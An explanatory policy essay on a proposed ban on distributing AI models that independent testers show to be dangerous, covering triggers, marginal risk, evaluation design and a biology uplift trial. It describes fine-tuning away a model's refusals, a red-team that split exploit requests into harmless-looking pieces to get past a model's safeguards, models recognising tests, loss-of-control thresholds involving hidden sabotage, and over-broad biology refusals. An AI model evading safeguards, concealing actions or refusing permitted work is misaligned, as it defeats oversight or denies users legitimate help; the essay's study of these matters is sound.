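# Banning the distribution of AI models that third-party testers show to be dangerous

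## What the ban would do and how it differs from other rules

A ban on distributing AI models that outside testers have shown to be dangerous is a proposed regulation for the most capable AI systems. Anyone could distribute a model until testers independent of its developer showed that it had dangerous capabilities. Distributing it would then be illegal, whether users reach it over the internet or download a copy. A dangerous capability is one that could cause or enable severe harm, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The rule's parts come from separate proposals, the earliest from 2023, rather than from a single text. Some bills before the US Congress in 2026 contain similar parts, but none had become law by early December.

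Unlike other rules, the ban treats models as legal by default. A developer can distribute an untested model, however capable, without proving it is safe.

### Weights, access and testing

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers again and again, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is essentially one file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify AI models much as the US government certifies aircraft, treats obtaining that file as equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without the expense.

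Developers give outsiders access to a model in two main ways. With access through an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another), the weights stay on computers the provider controls, and customers send in questions and get answers back. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them. Bengio and colleagues describe a longer scale, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models released with their code and training data, but the distinction between API access and downloadable weights matters most for the ban. A developer's choice between the two can be a short-lived business decision. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public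 through an API in July 2026 and by August was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2.

Most developers use safeguards to block access to some of what a model can do. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. The provider controls these safeguards when users reach the model through an API, but users can remove them from a model with open weights, often by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of new data. Fine-tuning also has legitimate uses, such as adapting a model to a minority language. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, David Evan Harris (2023) describes a Berkeley student who took 15 minutes to install on a laptop a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safety features. The student then asked it how to build a bomb from household materials and got an answer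 that was persuasive, if not always coherent.

Testing for dangerous capabilities differs from ordinary quality control because the tester wants to know the most a model can do for somebody who means harm. A refusal proves little if a user can train the model to stop refusing, so testing includes elicitation, which means trying many prompts, connecting the model to tools, and sometimes fine-tuning it. Some tests give the model a task, such as breaking into a mock company network. Others measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

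### One model, from release to ban

Suppose a developer opens API access to a model called Heron on 1 March and publishes its weights on 20 March. The developer needs no permission for either step. In April, a laboratory with no ties to the developer downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, and tests it on a mock company network. In most attempts, Heron gets from initial access to stealing the data with no human help. The laboratory writes up the result and its methods. This document is a finding, meaning a tester's recorded conclusion that a model has a dangerous capability.

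Up to this point every request to Heron and every download was lawful. Once the finding takes legal effect, the developer has to close the API to customers and take the weights down, and websites that host copies have to remove them. People who downloaded Heron in March still have it. A rival model that is just as good at hacking can stay on sale because nobody has tested it.

Two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 went through the first half of this sequence. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed US model from February. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16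 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI tested the model jointly with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST put the results online on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights.

In the testers' simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as step 11 on average and Kimi K3 as far as step 17, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly protected company networks on its own if someone directed it to do so and gave it initial access. Under the ban, that conclusion might have made it illegal to publish the model's weights. But the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and four publicly available closed models had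 completed the exercise in earlier tests. A law that treated Kimi K3's result as dangerous would also have covered those four.

### Who has to prove what, and when

The main alternatives to the ban are an approval regime, a duty to publish safety plans, and liability after harm. The four policies differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof.

| Rule | Who must show what | When | If nobody tests |
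|---|---|---|---|
| The ban | Outside testers: that the model is dangerous | At any time, typically after release | The model stays legal |
| Approval regime | The developer: that the model is safe enough | Before release, in some versions before training | The model stays off the market |
| Duty to publish safety plans | The developer: that it has a public plan and, in stricter versions, follows it | Usually before release | The model stays legal if the plan exists |
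| Liability after harm | The injured person: harm, its cause and usually carelessness; some versions make the developer prove care | After the harm | The model stays legal, and the missing tests may count against the developer in court |

*Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Under its design for AI, a developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a set size. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a more recent example from the summer of 2026, suggests making market access for every model, including those with open weights, conditional on passing tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control.

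American drug law has at different times allowed sale before safety testing and required testing first. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It shipped 633 crates. About a month later, after reports of deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association became the first to test the product for toxicity and found a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left, and more than 100 people died. The ban would follow roughly the same order, with release first, an outside test second and withdrawal third. If anything, withdrawal would be harder under the ban, because inspectors could not collect downloaded files as they could the remaining 234 gallons of the drug.

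Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to refuse, and if it did nothing, the firm could sell the drug. An approval system with such a deadline partly resembles the ban, which allows a model to be distributed unless testers show it to be dangerous.

A duty to publish safety plans restricts developers much less than the ban would. These plans, which the industry calls frontier AI safety frameworks, typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most such efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. The ban also attaches a consequence to a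 condition, but under a safety plan the developer picks the condition, runs the test and chooses the consequence. The duty to publish gives an outsider who finds something alarming no power over the release.

Liability rules allow a model to be distributed and make someone pay if it causes harm. Under the ordinary negligence standard, a developer that took due care owes nothing. *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes two stricter tiers. For general-purpose systems trained with more than about 10²³ calculations, courts would presume negligence and the developer would have to prove that it took care. Above about 10²⁵, liability would be strict, so the developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been, as the law already requires for abnormally dangerous activities. A victim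 could recover the full sum from any one of the developer, the provider or the company that built the model into a product, and those companies would divide the cost among themselves. The threat of having to pay should make developers careful, but it is a weaker deterrent against harms too large for any company to pay for, which are the kind the ban is meant to prevent.

The ban's weakness, which appears in the last column of the table, is that it would give developers a reason to keep testers away if testing stayed voluntary. A test could only lose a developer the right to distribute its model, whereas under an approval regime the same developer would ask for the test. In August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, the Trump administration settled the details of its tests of the hacking abilities of the most advanced US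 models, and those tests are voluntary (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). So for the ban to work, either testers must probably be able to examine a model without the developer's cooperation, which open weights permit and an API permits only in part, or the law must require developers to let testers in. Such a requirement is compatible with the ban as long as an unfinished test does not delay the release.

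### Early proposals, 2023 and 2024

The first detailed plans leaned towards requiring approval before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) described a licence that developers would need before widely deploying a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. It reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation looked inadequate.

Sam Marks's *Thoughts on open source AI*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 3 November 2023, proposed adapting a custom from computer security, though it opened with a warning that Marks endorsed it only about 50%. A researcher who finds a security hole in a widely used system tells the people it affects, gives them time to fix it (90 days when Google broke SHA-1, a standard cryptographic tool), and then publishes. Similarly, before anyone released a model's weights, evaluators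 would look for new harms it could cause, using fine-tuning and the best tools available. They would disclose their findings, and the release would wait until society had defences. Marks set no deadline, and the wait could last a decade. Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread from July 2024, took up the idea for the case where open models catch up with closed ones, but called for a fixed period because an open-ended process could easily get bogged down in red tape and special interests.

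Marks's procedure is in effect an approval regime, because a model cannot be released until it has been evaluated. A reader objected in a comment on the post that nobody could ever show that a model causes no new harms, because the list of possible ones is endless, and that outside evaluators could not evaluate all the variants that small developers make. The ban avoids both objections because it does not require developers to prove that a model is safe, and a variant that nobody has examined is legal.

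The end of the post describes a policy much closer to the ban. Marks expected that there would be concrete evidence of danger by the time open models became dangerous, for instance because closed models of the same scale had already shown it. A policy that takes effect only on such evidence would keep most of the safety benefit and do little harm if the fears turned out to be wrong. This is still the best short argument for the ban. It depends on the evidence arriving in time, which Marks also doubted, because a few evaluators may miss dangers that millions of users later discover, and a model that is harmless at release may become dangerous once someone can combine it with a stronger one.

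Harris published his case against exemptions for open models on 4 December 2023, while companies were lobbying the European Union for them. He had set out to find rules specifically for open models but came to think that nearly all of them made sense for closed models too, though closed developers could comply more easily. The ban treats API access and open weights alike for much the same reason. Harris also wanted measures that go beyond the ban: registration of every model above a threshold, no distribution of unregistered models, independent audits, and a regulator that could block deployment.

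The Future of Life Institute's proposal of 17 June 2024, a reply to a policy roadmap from a group of US senators, came closest to giving testers the final decision. Independent auditors, employed or accredited by the government, would have "the authority to prohibit the release" of an advanced system if they identified a significant unresolved risk to the public. But the proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer and requires a licence for distribution, so an advanced model that no auditor had examined could not be legally distributed. None of these early plans gave auditors a veto while keeping models legal by default.

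*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a report from the same year by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compares restricting open weights with two other options. The government could promote openness, or it could keep evaluating models for evidence of unacceptable risk and build up the capacity to respond. The ban resembles the second option, but with the response fixed in advance. NTIA named the cost to the government as a major drawback of continuous evaluation, and the ban would share that drawback because somebody has to pay for constant testing.

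### What any version has to settle

Anyone drafting such a law today has few existing standards to draw on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Drafters of any version of the ban would need to answer four questions.

1. What danger triggers it? Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks, and stronger models were already on sale. A legislature has to say whether that is enough, and whether it matters what people could do without the model.
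2. How do testers show the danger? A model can look harmless with its safeguards on and alarming after a little fine-tuning, so the law has to say which of the two the testers should examine.
3. Who decides that a finding is good enough to end distribution? The choice could lie with the testers themselves, as the Future of Life Institute proposed for its auditors, or with an agency or a court that reviews their work.
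4. Which acts become illegal? *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) separates release, which means handing the weights to a third party, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them, possibly only inside the company that trained the model. A law that forbids release alone would leave every API open, and one that forbids all deployment would stop a developer from using its own model in-house.

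## Which capabilities count, and how much danger is enough

Proposals to restrict dangerous AI models mostly name the same abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out major cyberattacks, and escaping human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of all three, and the tests Just Security proposed cover largely the same abilities. It is harder to define these abilities in law and to set the level at which each becomes too dangerous.

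A model's size is easy to count but is a poor guide to its ability, so regulating models above a certain size wouldn't reliably avoid the problem. NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, give an example. A presidential order had described the models of concern as having tens of billions of weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to fit that description, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which did fit, on several standard tests.

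### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

Biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to name in a statute, because the harm is unmistakable and almost nobody has a lawful reason to cause it. It is harder to say how much help from a model should count. Testers cannot have volunteers build a weapon to find out, so they rely on substitutes such as expert ratings, and experts disagree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, reports that specialists scored its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, meaning its advice was no better than textbooks or a simple web search.

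Hacking is easier to measure, because testers can have a model attack real software on an isolated machine. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had to write exploits (code that makes a program do what an attacker wants) for known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5, a model from July. But the test left out some of the browser's defences, and the next version of Firefox had already fixed the flaws, so the score is not a direct measure of how much damage the model could do.

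California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models that the governor vetoed, eventually defined this danger as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. That threshold is precise, but testers cannot tell from it which score predicts such harm. Anthropic instead looks at how independently a model works. A model in its lower tier gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but needs people to complete a large operation. A model in the upper tier runs whole operations alone and develops new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier and wrote that it was getting closer to the upper one.

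Escape from human control is the hardest to define, because it depends on both where people use a model and what it can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and hide their actions well enough to make irreversible sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects this danger to arise mostly inside major AI companies at first. The same model could meet the description on its developer's servers but not on a student's laptop, and a ban on distribution would not cover the developer's own use of it.

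A related threshold concerns models that speed up AI research. Anthropic would treat it as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that an earlier version of this threshold had been reached, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's November decision that its newest model was still below the threshold. He cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Most outside testers would struggle to settle that dispute, since much of the evidence is in the company's internal records.

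Drafters who worry about leaving something out can add a catch-all, as SB 1047 did with "other grave harms to public safety and security". In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader feared that judges would interpret the bill however it was politically convenient, and another offered to bet that they would stick to the text. A catch-all would be riskier in the ban than in SB 1047, because testers would in effect decide what the law prohibits.

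### Ability, uplift and risk

The ban could depend on any of three facts about a model. An ability trigger depends on what the model can do. An uplift trigger depends on how much the model helps a person do harm. A risk trigger depends on how much harm is likely once the model is available, given its safeguards, the people who would misuse it and the defences they would face.

A model can meet one of these triggers and not another. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that British and American testers examined in July, would meet an ability trigger set at attacking small company networks. Whether it would meet an uplift trigger depends on the attacker. An attacker who could already get help from the four stronger closed models would gain little from Kimi K3, but one blocked by those models' safeguards might gain a lot.

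Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a closer case. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which requires a model to be able to replace rare experts. It also said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A ban on distributing models that can replace those experts would not have covered Mythos 5, but a ban based on uplift might have.

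Safeguards matter mainly under a risk trigger. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of a single underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it. An ability trigger would treat the two alike, but a risk trigger could allow Fable. Anthropic treats the previous version, 5.1, as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but because of the safeguards it rates the remaining risk of catastrophe as low, "but still not negligible".

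A weak model can also be dangerous. Suppose that 10,000 people a year attempt some attack and one succeeds. A clumsy model that raises the success rate to three in 10,000 would fail any test of skill, and nearly all its users would still fail, but the number of successful attacks would triple.

The triggers also need different evidence. To establish an ability, testers need the model and some computers. To establish uplift, they need a comparison, often an experiment in which only some participants have the model. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause the harm and how good the defences are, and testers can't learn either by testing the model. An ability trigger therefore best suits a ban that relies on third-party testing, though it is also the most likely to ban models that don't increase the danger.

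### Marginal risk

The usual way to ask whether a model makes a difference is to estimate its marginal risk:

*marginal risk = P(harm with the model available) − P(harm with only what else is available)*

P is the probability of a given harm over a given period, such as a mass-casualty attack within a year. "What else is available" includes textbooks, the internet, other tools and the models already in circulation. If the yearly chance of an attack is 2% without the new model and 3% with it, the marginal risk is one percentage point. The marginal risk can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

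The argument for measuring danger this way is that banning a model can prevent only the harm that the model adds. If a chatbot repeats bomb-making instructions from a public library, people could still find them in the library after the chatbot was banned.

NTIA relied on marginal risk in 2024 when it advised against restricting open weights for the time being. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It recommended that the government choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. It said officials should consider acting once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. The strictest response on NTIA's list would end all public distribution of a model, including through an API.

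That is the same outcome as under the ban, but NTIA would weigh the benefits first. A model that greatly speeds up vaccine research and slightly increases the danger of an attack could pass NTIA's comparison and still be prohibited under a ban based only on danger.

SB 1047 originally included a similar comparison in its definition of a "hazardous capability", which is quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. A model had such a capability if it could help someone cause any of several named harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were, roughly, those above a certain size or of similar ability.

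A supporter of the bill, arguing online, paraphrased the end of that clause as "without access to the model", but changing "a" to "the" makes a large difference. If the comparison is with a world that lacks this particular model, a developer can point to a rival's equally dangerous one and argue that its own adds nothing. If the comparison is with a world that has no covered models, the developer can't use that argument, and the tenth dangerous model counts as just as hazardous as the first.

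SB 1047 put no number on "significantly". The vagueness mattered less there because the developer bore the burden of proof. To declare a model safe, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. Under the ban, testers have to show that a model is dangerous, so a vague word would tend to keep doubtful models on the market.

### How small steps add up

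Comparing a model's danger with that of models already available is seriously flawed because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 2%, and the law bans any model that adds more than two percentage points. Five developers then release models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last and each adding one point. The law allows all five releases, which together raise the yearly chance to 7%.

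| Release | Chance of harm afterwards | Increase over the moment before | Increase over the original 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |

The danger has more than tripled without any release breaking the two-point limit, because each increase becomes the baseline for the next release.

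The obvious remedy is to have testers compare every model with the same baseline, the world as it was on a chosen date. The third release would then be illegal, because it brings the total to three points above the original 2%. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which depends on what a team could do with the model that it could not do in a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023".

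Testing the third model by itself against the fixed baseline will show the full three points if each new model can do everything its predecessors could and a little more. But if the models add separate dangers, for example because each is good at a different kind of attack, each adds only one point and passes. To catch that case, the law would have to count the combined effect of all the models in use, and the first two developers would then use up the allowance for everyone else.

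A ban with a fixed baseline would also cover models that make no difference. A sixth model as capable as the fifth would be five points over the original 2%, though it adds nothing to the current 7%. Regulators should ban both if the fifth is available only through an API, but banning the sixth achieves very little if the fifth's weights are already on thousands of computers. NTIA similarly wrote that restrictions on open weights work best before a capability first appears in an open model.

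The comparison also gets harder as the date recedes. A tester in 2030 would have to estimate what people could have done with the AI of 2023, even though vaccines, software defences and laboratory equipment had all changed since. A sensible compromise would keep the AI models of 2023 as the baseline but take everything else as it is at the time of the test. The ability to exploit a flaw that everybody had since repaired would then no longer count against a model, but developers still couldn't use a rival's dangerous release to justify their own.

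Developers have a strong incentive to prefer the moving baseline. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in the version in force since February 2026, on the grounds that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. The new version allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose risks anyway. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report containing it.

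### Anthropic's thresholds in practice

Anthropic sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use an existing weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model from design to release in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

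By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was treating several of its models, including Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, as past the lower threshold, but none as past the higher one. It called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the higher threshold because it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the result but objected that it rested on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no third party had checked it.

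The November decision on Mythos 5.2 looks a little like the ratchet. Expert teams used the model on a demanding biology exercise, and graders estimated that repeating the work without it would take 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5, an earlier model, was 8.4 days. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. He also complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what number would have changed the decision. A court would probably ask for that number before upholding a ban.

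Anthropic can also change its thresholds, and it rewrote the higher one on 26 May 2026, shortly before Mythos 5 came out. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the new wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. But it said Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced groups, and a model that can do that might well have met the old wording. A company is free to revise a voluntary policy, but under the ban the legislature or an agency would have to settle the wording before anyone tested the model.

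### Attackers and defenders

Many dangerous abilities are dual-use, meaning they also have legitimate uses. In the online debate over SB 1047, an opponent compared AI models to printers and laser cutters, which do whatever the user instructs and are legal to sell. A supporter compared them instead to an employment agency that advertises brilliant staff who will commit crimes on request.

Finding flaws in software is the clearest example, because defenders who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it search for it in the same way. Anthropic tries to separate the two groups by the kind of code they examine. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but refuses to look in compiled programs, the finished form that attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic admits that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

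This line separates defensive requests from offensive ones, and a provider can enforce it only while it controls the model. The weights contain both abilities, so banning the whole model would take it away from defenders as well as attackers.

A model that blocks harmful requests can still contribute to a harmful task if users split it into requests that look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly known flaws. The model blocked requests that stated the goal, so the testers broke the work into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions they got a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic's rules allowed each piece that Fable 5.1 wrote.

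Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could make up for missing expertise by having teams of biologists use it to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The ability to replace a specialist, which defines the higher threshold for weapons, also made the model useful for protecting crops. Blocking the whole subject is no solution either. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions set off Fable 5's restrictions.

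A list of capabilities can identify the abilities that help attackers most, but some of those abilities also help defenders. Legislators could narrow the list to complete criminal tasks, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom. Anthropic already uses such tasks to test its safeguards. But a model good enough to help authorised security testers could probably do them too, so a ban based on the narrower list might cover many of the same models.

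## How testers show that a model is dangerous

Once a legislature names a capability and sets a threshold, testers have to show that a particular model reaches that threshold. They do this with an evaluation, an experiment that ends in a written conclusion. A developer that could be barred from distributing a model because of that conclusion would look for mistakes in every step of the evaluation.

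### From a threat to a conclusion

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario, a description of who wants to do harm, what they already know, what they can afford and how the model would help them. For Heron, the imaginary model from the example of release and ban, the laboratory might picture a criminal with ordinary computer skills who has bought a stolen password to a company with 50 employees. The choice of scenario matters because a model that gives a state's intelligence service no new abilities could still be very useful to that criminal.

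The testers then choose tasks that substitute for the crime. For hacking, they can use a mock network that runs the same software as a real one. In biology, they work with a harmless organism or have specialists grade a written plan. Someone then has to argue that success on the substitute task predicts success with a weapon.

Testers then try to elicit the model's dangerous capabilities, where possible using a version that does not refuse requests. The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in October that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Testers therefore have to describe the whole set-up so that others can repeat the test.

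Testers should write down their scoring method before the first run. If they choose it afterwards, they can pick whichever measure makes the results look most alarming. They also have to decide whether to score a model by its average run or its best one. Suppose one model gets halfway through an attack every time, and another finishes half its attempts and fails the rest at the first step. Their average scores are about equal, but only the second can carry out the attack.

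Unless the law has an ability trigger, testers then need a baseline to compare the score with. The laboratory could measure how well an older model, free hacking tools, or people with the criminal's level of skill do on the same task. If the law takes safeguards into account, testers also need to estimate how well the safeguards work. They do this by measuring how much skill, time and money a person needs to get a blocked capability out of the model. Careful testers report that effort without publishing the method.

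Testers should conclude only what the task can show. If nobody was defending the mock network, Heron's success supports a claim about small companies with weak security, but not one about a bank.

### Why a failed test proves little

If the records show Heron stealing data from the network without help, Heron can do it. The success could still be misleading, for instance if the solution was in the training data or a tester gave a hint, but another laboratory can check for both by changing the task and running it again.

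A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may have refused, lacked a tool, run out of time or recognised that it was in a test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, lists awareness of being tested among the reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough.

Testers may also miss a danger because they stop too early. Suppose Heron succeeds in 1% of its attempts. In 50 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of failing every time. A criminal who lets it try 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. Even 300 failures in a row would show, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1%.

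This asymmetry suits the ban, which never requires anyone to prove that a model is safe. It also means an evaluation that finds no danger should have no legal effect. If developers could use such an evaluation as a certificate of safety, they would have a reason to hire testers who don't try very hard.

Claims about uplift are less one-sided. A difference between two groups of people can arise by chance, and as more testers look for one, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will find a false difference.

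### Questions, agent tasks and trials

Question sets are the easiest evidence to gather. Testers ask the model questions whose answers experts already know, and anyone with access can repeat the test. By 2025 the leading models were outperforming experts on several question sets about laboratory biology. But a high score doesn't show that a beginner could get the knowledge out of the model and use it, particularly as experts write the questions in technical language that beginners don't know. A question set is therefore weak proof of danger on its own, and is more useful for choosing which models to examine more thoroughly.

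In an agent task, such as the mock network, the model uses tools to carry out the work itself. Agent tasks probably provide the best evidence for a ban triggered by a model's abilities. The log records every command, so a judge does not have to rely on the testers' opinion, and the developer's own experts can rerun the attack. The developer's best objection is that the test environment was too easy. Agent tasks work well for testing harms carried out on computers, but much less well for harms that require physical work.

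A controlled trial can test whether a model helps people do manual work. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how many people in each complete the task. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be a coincidence is good evidence that the model caused it. Trials measure uplift more directly than question sets or agent tasks do, but they are slow and expensive, and the largest one so far in a biology laboratory was inconclusive.

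### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally detect dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI.

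The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher and no written instructions. They received only a goal for each task and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring out small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a common laboratory virus, and measuring RNA. The researchers announced in advance that their main result would be the share of people who completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

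Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four out of five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 6% of such trials.

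Other comparisons favoured AI a little more. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without, which does meet the standard. This evidence is weaker, though, because excluding dropouts can make the groups less alike. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps the researchers split the work into, 21 were completed by a larger share of the AI group.

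To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model fitted after the trial. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the AI models may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter, or they may have more than doubled it.

The models' scores on question sets suggested a larger effect. But the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. They may have lacked the knowledge to ask good questions or spot bad answers, or they may have needed more than four hours of training.

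The trial supports the narrow claim that the leading models in the summer of 2025 did not enable many beginners to complete this work within eight weeks. It does not show that they gave no help, and it is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which it did not test. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by that autumn Anthropic was treating several newer models as able to give people with basic training significant help with known weapons.

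Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. But the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project.

### How many people a trial needs

The trial turned out to be too small. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the main tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. Far fewer people succeeded, and a trial needs more participants when success is rare. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

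A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

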